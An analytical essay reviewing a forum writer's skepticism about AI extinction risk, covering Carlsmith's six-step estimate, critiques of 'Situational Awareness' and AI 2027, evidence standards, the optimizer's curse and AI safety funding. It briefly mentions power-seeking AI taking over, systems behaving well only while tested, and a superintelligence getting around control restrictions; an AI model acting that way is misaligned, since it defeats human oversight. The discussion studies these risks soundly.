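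Prominent warnings have since become blunter. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the well-known researcher Paul Christiano sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Both men work on AI safety, so their views are little evidence of what the wider field thinks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) gives some sign of wider unease, reporting a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

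Stating a 10% risk without support does not meet fergusq's request for research that estimates the risk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them.

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which another commenter recommended, at least shows where its number comes from. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

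1. Building AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
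5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. The inputs are his own judgments. Reviewers of the report who made their own estimates got anywhere from far below 0.01% to more than 75%, so the method has not measured the risk.

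Splitting the estimate into steps does help locate a disagreement, though. fergusq puts the chance of ASI at less than 1% per decade. If they treated Carlsmith's systems as equivalent to ASI, they could give his first step a probability of at most about 4% by 2070. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the total would fall to about 0.3%. Nearly all of the difference would then come from how soon such AI is possible, and fergusq would not need to dispute anything Carlsmith wrote about its motives.

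### "Situational Awareness" and its orders of magnitude

In 2024 fergusq shifted from criticizing a lack of research to criticizing faulty arguments. They thought Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" persuaded readers mainly by telling a story. It opens by claiming that a few hundred people understand what is coming and everyone else is oblivious, which fergusq compared to the way conspiracy theorists dismiss anyone who disagrees. It then describes a race in which America must lead, China steals American discoveries, and Europe hardly appears. fergusq stressed that they did not suspect bad intent.

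fergusq's best criticism is of Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner added that the model was still "hobbled", and that better prompts, tools and further training would release its abilities. fergusq called this a soft retreat from claiming that AI is at a high-schooler's level to claiming that it could be if somebody removed the obstacles. They also asked why ten thousand copies of this high-schooler were not already doing AI research, if it is as straightforward as Aschenbrenner said.

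The commenters mostly disputed a smaller point. Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", each of which is a factor of ten. fergusq called the OOM a "made-up unit". One commenter protested that an order of magnitude is a perfectly clear mathematical idea. fergusq answered that the trouble was knowing what had grown tenfold: computing power, algorithms or capabilities? Another reader then quoted Aschenbrenner's own explanation, which amounts to this sum:

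total OOMs = log₁₀(growth in computing power) + log₁₀(gain in algorithmic efficiency) + log₁₀(gain from "unhobbling")

With 100 times more computing power and algorithms 10 times as efficient, for example, the first two terms give 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. The reader was right that Aschenbrenner had defined the unit. People can count computing power and estimate algorithmic efficiency by experiment, as Patel and Han did. But the reader admitted that the third term was "hand-wavy", so the total is partly a guess. fergusq's more important point also holds, because defining OOMs does not show how much intelligence each one adds.

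fergusq gave the example of image generators, which make sharper pictures when they have more computing power. In their view that brought the generators no closer to AGI. The reader thought that OpenAI's video model Sora had also picked up something about gravity and about objects continuing to exist when out of sight. fergusq granted that this last ability could count as new.

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner wrote that it was strikingly plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That claim can be tested because it has a date, unlike the statement by fergusq's friends that dangerous AI was only a matter of time.

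### Stories, improvised models and mismatched evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* generalizes these criticisms into three faults. The first is relying on narrative arguments. fergusq's main examples are AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. fergusq argues that a coherent plot can make a chain of events seem inevitable, even though another writer can always give the story a different ending.

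In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many try anyway. fergusq took the gold to stand for godlike AI that the companies cannot make, and the king's threat to stand for bankruptcy. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for making AI safe, and the king to stand for AI that kills everyone. If readers can draw opposite lessons from the parable, it is not evidence for either. But calling the book "entirely based on narrative arguments" is an exaggeration, because Yudkowsky and Soares also argue directly that developers cannot choose what goals training produces in AI systems.

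The second fault is trusting ad-hoc predictive models, which their makers build for one occasion on their own assumptions. AI 2027 came with such models, and fergusq considers their inputs, and therefore their results, made up. The commenter who objected to the two blog posts also complained that fergusq had not said what was wrong with the models. fergusq replied that there was no academic consensus about AI 2027 because it was not an academic work and researchers had not discussed it much, and that this lack of uptake suggested scientists did not find it a solid foundation. But academics leave a lot of work unread, both good and bad. Naming one doubtful assumption and showing how much the forecast changes with it would have been more convincing.

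Another critic of AI 2027 made a more specific objection, arguing that the scenario rests on its makers' intuitive guesses. The commenter considers this a legitimate way to forecast, but thinks readers could easily miss that it was used. 80,000 Hours spent $160,000 on a 34-minute video about AI 2027 that, according to the commenter, never mentions the reliance on guesses.

The third fault is to use evidence for one thing as evidence for another. AI 2027 relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, as did many people. fergusq objected that the tasks covered a narrow domain, that many were unrealistic even as programming tasks, and that a trend in coding did not show progress elsewhere. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark, which raises the score without improving general ability to the same degree.

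The warning was sound, but evidence from other kinds of work has weakened it. Results on the Remote Labor Index, which covers much more than software, have also risen steeply. Using METR's approach, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. This result from a separate team partly supports METR's, but cybersecurity is close to programming, so it is weak evidence about other work.

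### The dispute over the word "evidence"

The longest exchange under the post was about what fergusq meant by evidence. In the opening paragraph, fergusq wrote that many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon share a "thorough lack of any evidence". When a commenter objected that METR's work and benchmarks were evidence, though not strong evidence, fergusq asked where they had ever claimed that there was no evidence worth considering. They said that some rigorous studies provided "some meager evidence". They later added a note saying they had meant evidence as in evidence-based policy, which excludes intuitions and anecdotes.

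The commenter accused fergusq of switching between the two meanings, and the post supports the accusation. fergusq quotes a passage from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, about governments that may have to act on "limited evidence", and presents it as an example of people claiming that evidence is not required. Limited evidence is not the same as no evidence. fergusq replied that this was splitting hairs, but the title and argument of the post depend on the difference.

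fergusq defended a strict standard with the example of creationism. A creationist can call the complexity of life evidence for a designer, and without a minimum bar everybody would have to take that seriously. But there is a simpler reason to reject the argument. An observation supports a theory to the extent that it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, and evolution also leads us to expect complex life. We can judge METR's results in the same way. Steady growth in the length of tasks is more likely if powerful AI is near than if progress is about to stall, so it counts for something, even if it does not count for much.

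fergusq was more persuasive about how to tell good studies from bad ones. They had reviewed papers for computer science conferences and found the general quality low. Peer review removed the worst, but serious errors still got through, and they often cited unreviewed papers themselves. What matters most, they wrote, is whether a study survives criticism after publication and whether other researchers can replicate it. This is a better standard than the one in the 2022 post, which treated the shortage of peer-reviewed studies as a major failing. It also gives more credit to something like Carlsmith's report, which had named critics but no journal.

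A commenter who had worked in both academia and EA thought that EA did badly even by this standard. Scientists had quickly debunked a supposed new superconductor, but few people had followed up METR's studies, and many had accepted AI 2027 at face value. The commenter on the other side pointed out that academia also makes long-lasting mistakes, such as the Alzheimer's research that used doctored images and attracted major funding. Those failures are a reason to check published work more carefully, so they don't excuse a field that checks less.

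### How the forecasts have moved

Researchers' forecasts can change a lot between surveys. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 it was a 50% chance by 2059. In the 2023 survey, the date moved up to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

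The forecast moved by two years over six years, then by twelve years in a single year. The respondents may have been reacting sensibly to new models, but an estimate that can move so far in a year is imprecise. The dates also depend on the wording of the question. In 2016, researchers gave much later dates when asked about the full automation of labour, which is conceptually similar. fergusq could fairly cite both facts against anyone who treats these dates as reliable. But they don't support fergusq's own confidence that AGI is far off, since the researchers moved their dates earlier.

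An earlier date for capable AI does not by itself show a greater danger, and treating it as proof would be an example of the third fault in fergusq's list. The date moved by twelve years, but the median answer on extinction stayed at 5%.

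## Whether effective altruists should fund work on AI risk

fergusq's advice about money does not depend on their forecast. In the late reply under the 2022 post, they wrote that AI risk is a poor choice for interventions "regardless of what probability we assign" to AGI in the near future. Their reasons come from the other two factors in the ITN framework. Companies, universities and governments already work on AI risk, so it is not neglected. Nobody can show that today's research will help with a technology that does not exist, so it is not tractable.

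This argument met less resistance than the forecast did. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment. Mathers thought that society should spend something on the risk, but was unsure how much EA money should go to it, if any. He wrote that effective altruists are looking for the single best use of their money, and that many worthwhile projects are not the best use. He himself gives to animal welfare. He also mentioned an argument, which he associates with David Thorstad, that slightly reducing one existential risk may be worth little if another will probably destroy humanity within a few centuries.

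### Tractability

fergusq thinks that nobody can research AGI before it exists. It may work on entirely different principles from current systems, in which case lessons about making those systems safe would not carry over. They wrote that most AI safety research goes into "unimportant sidetracks" with no measurable effect on the risk. They see the same problem with regulation. Politicians who do not know which technology to regulate can only ban AI research altogether, and they could never lift the ban, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

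An example shows how low tractability has to be for this argument to work. Suppose there is a 1% chance that ASI arrives within a decade and a 10% chance that it then kills all 8 billion people. That is 8 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the world spends $1.85 billion a year on the problem, an extra $1 million raises spending by about 0.054%. Let *T* be tractability, the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources. Then:

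lives saved per extra $1 million = 80,000 × *T* × 0.054 ≈ 4,300 × *T*

- If *T* = 0, the money saves nobody, and it would still save nobody if the stakes were a million times larger.
- If *T* = 0.001, it saves about 4 people.
- If *T* = 0.05, it saves about 215 people.

A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 saves 200 people with the same money. In this example, a tractability of 0.05 is therefore enough to justify funding AI safety, but one very close to zero is not. Long-termists would also count future generations, which makes the stakes far larger and the required tractability far smaller, though still above zero.

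fergusq needs tractability to be practically zero, and their argument doesn't establish that. It establishes that nobody can prove the research will help. Someone who sees a 90% chance that *T* is zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.5 should use the average, 0.05.

The claim that the verdict holds at any probability is also doubtful. With a 0.1% chance of ASI instead of 1%, *T* would have to be about 0.46, which is a lot to expect of any research field. Vasco Grilo, who commented on Chappell's post, guessed that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million, and at that level no plausible *T* would be enough. The probability also affects tractability. If ASI arrives soon, developers will have had little time to find entirely different methods, so it will more likely be based on current ones, and research on current models will more likely apply to it.

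### Neglectedness

fergusq wrote in January 2026 that AI safety research already had massive funds. Philanthropic spending has risen steeply. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The expected donations of the 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, against about $570 million in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the list counts some money twice because funders give through one another. It also leaves out what AI companies, universities and governments spend themselves.

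On these numbers, an extra $1 million increased philanthropic funding by about 0.18% in 2025 and 0.054% in 2026. By the last factor in the ITN formula, the same donation does less than a third as much good as it did a year earlier. Funding may keep growing. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out 10% a year would produce $37 billion in new giving, and if only a tenth of that went to AI safety, current funding would triple.

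AI development receives vastly more money than AI safety. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will together spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly for AI infrastructure. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at as much as $828 billion. Even the lower figure is about 390 times the philanthropic funding for safety. The ITN formula doesn't count money spent on causing a problem, so ratios like this don't show that safety is neglected, though people often cite them for that purpose. The ratio is more relevant to importance, since heavy investment may bring powerful AI sooner.

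fergusq's list of who already works on the problem is too generous, though. They point out that almost every university researches AI, but most of that research has nothing to do with safety. They also count the AI companies, while arguing in another comment that there is a limit to how much a for-profit company can care about safety, and that talk of dangerous models is partly marketing. If that is right, the companies' own safety work is a poor substitute for independent work. And in 2022 fergusq complained that there was very little research on estimating existential risk, which makes at least that part of the field sound neglected.

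Staff may now be scarcer than money. The funders on Manifund's list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time employees working on AI safety grants, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work and that it sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. An ordinary donor should therefore expect an extra $1,000 to achieve less than it would have a few years ago, while a skilled person who moves into the field may achieve a lot. fergusq's neglectedness argument is a stronger objection to donating to AI safety than to working on it.

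### Research on existing models

Researchers can measurably reduce bad behaviour in existing AI systems. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and can then count how often the chatbots still comply.

So safety research does have measurable effects, but fergusq's claim was about effects on existential risk. A much more capable system might fail in ways that nobody has a test for, or behave well only while people are testing it. Success with current models therefore mostly doesn't answer the objection about future systems.

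One past case gives some reason to think that methods developed on one technology can carry over to a later one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of system. But the method also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, and may have sped up AI development. fergusq has warned that the value of AI interventions "might even be negative", and speeding up AI development is one way that could happen.

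One successful transfer isn't enough to estimate how often safety methods will transfer. A better test would be to apply methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to later and more capable generations, and measure how much of their effect survives. If most methods stopped working after a generation or two, fergusq's position would look much stronger.

Some of the funded work also depends less on how ASI will be built. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose benchmarks and data help the public follow AI progress. It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose work includes AI control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if its developers cannot trust it. Restricting what a system may access, for example, could be useful with many kinds of AI. A superintelligence might get around the restrictions,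 but that objection is separate from the claim that the research studies the wrong technology.

### Acting on weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could catch society unprepared. fergusq was alarmed that a prominent expert panel would argue this way, and objected to phrases such as "impending risk" when, by the report's own account, there is little evidence. The wording is more dramatic than necessary, but the passage gives the risks of acting too early as well as too late, without recommending which to accept.

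fergusq's main critic under *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* defended the same reasoning. Keeping the status quo is also a decision, the critic wrote, and if there is no solid evidence then doing nothing is not evidence-based either. fergusq called this a false choice. Money that does not go to AI can go to another cause with proven benefits, so the real alternatives are "acting on AI without evidence" and "acting on another cause area with evidence".

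That is a good answer for a charitable donor, who can always give to something else. It works less well for a government, which can require AI companies to undergo safety tests without taking money from malaria prevention. The International AI Safety Report was written for policymakers, so fergusq was judging it by a donor's standard.

fergusq also worried about where a lower standard would lead. The creationist in their comparison could go on to argue in the manner of Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is worthwhile because the possible reward is infinite. By the critic's reasoning, fergusq wrote, they could persuade the critic to fund anything. This is a real danger for people who multiply an invented probability by an enormous stake. The critic had not asked for that, however. They favoured shrinking highly uncertain estimates, said that advocates of AI risk often fail to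 do so, and agreed that many of those advocates greatly overestimate tractability.

The critic rejected the idea that a cause must meet a minimum standard before anyone may compare it with others. They asked fergusq to imagine one stock that very likely returns 1 to 2% and another that very likely returns 0 to 10%. If every return within each range is equally likely, the first stock averages 1.5% and the second averages 5%. The second does worse only about 15% of the time, so certainty alone is a bad reason to choose the first.

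fergusq did not answer the example directly, but it has a weakness. Investors can estimate a stock's range from its past returns. Nobody has a record of how much past grants have reduced the risk of extinction, so for AI safety the range is itself a guess.

### The optimizer's curse

Another commenter pointed out a further problem with choosing between guesses, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Every estimate contains error, and a person who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one with a large error in its favour. *Optimizer's curse*, a topic page on the EA Forum, quotes an example from their paper. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 1. The option that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85 on average.

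The curse favours uncertain causes, because their estimates have more room to be far too high. Smith and Winkler's correction pulls each estimate towards a prior, which is what one would have expected before studying the option. If the prior has a mean of zero, the correction is:

corrected estimate = raw estimate × 1 / (1 + (*e* / *s*)²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of the errors and *s* is the standard deviation of the true values. Suppose that *s* is 1, which is the same as a prior variance of 1:

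- For a well-studied cause with *e* = 1, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.
- For a speculative cause with *e* = 10, it is 1 / (1 + 100) = 1/101.

The speculative cause needs a raw estimate about 50 times as high to come out equal. The commenter's rule of thumb, a hundredfold discount for ten times the uncertainty, was harsher. The rule is nearly exact when the errors in both causes' estimates are much larger than the differences in true value.

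In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal tested the correction in a simulation with 15 well-studied and 15 speculative interventions. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative ones were four times as large. Picking the intervention with the highest raw estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives.

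The critic accepted the correction and replied that the uncertain cause could still rank higher after it. The formula allows this because, as titotal stresses, the discount depends on the ratio of *e* to *s*. If the true values of speculative projects also vary ten times as much, then *s* is 10, the ratio is 1 and the multiplier is back to 1/2. AI safety may well be like this, since a project could achieve nothing or help prevent a catastrophe. Nobody has measured how widely the true values vary, so the curse is a strong reason to distrust high estimates for AI safety but does not show that it is worse than the alternatives.

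In June 2026, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applied the idea to existential risk. It simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats using estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the top threat's chance of destroying humanity by a factor of about 60,000. titotal warns that the true figure could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. Much of the result comes from the assumed prior, under which only one threat in 100,000 has more than a 1% chance of causing extinction. Someone who thinks that AI differs from a randomly chosen threat has no reason to start from that prior. Still, the simulation is a good reason to be wary of lists that rank existential risks by guesswork.

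GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists trust on global health, discounts weak evidence instead of rejecting it. Most of the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, so GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13. This is closer to the critic's approach than to fergusq's minimum standard, although most claims about AI risk would need a larger discount.

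### What fergusq supports

fergusq is not against studying AI risk. They call themselves a proponent of research and accept that preliminary results are a good enough reason to fund more of it, because confirming or refuting them is valuable either way. *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* has a similar argument: when an uncertain cause looks exceptionally promising, research that clears up the uncertainty is worth more, since it may redirect many other people. This concession matters because research makes up much of what AI safety funders pay for. fergusq can still say that the research is not tractable or has enough money already, but not that weak evidence alone rules it out.

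fergusq also supports several kinds of AI policy. They wrote that the International AI Safety Report lists many realistic threats, such as deepfakes, and that studying and regulating these is "nice", but they don't think such work saves enough lives per dollar to be an EA cause area. The critic suggested requiring companies that train very large models to accept outside audits, partly because this would produce better evidence about the risks. fergusq considered a blanket ban the only way to regulate an unknown technology, and did not respond to this proposal, which would avoid such a ban.

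fergusq recommends preparing for unknown dangers through the Finnish policy of *huoltovarmuus*, or security of supply, under which the state makes sure that society's critical functions continue in a crisis. In recent years the policy has grown to cover digital infrastructure, election interference on social media and unspecified cyberthreats. fergusq thinks it is fine to prepare for hypothetical AI threats in the same way, alongside more tangible ones, because the work costs little and has a huge impact in a crisis.

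The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with a strict standard of evidence. fergusq accepts cheap precautions against dangers that nobody can yet specify and asks for strong evidence only before drastic ones. This rule would be a reasonable way for a government to handle the evidence dilemma. However, although backup systems and emergency supplies would help after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, they would do little about a permanent loss of control over AI, because there would be no recovery to prepare for.
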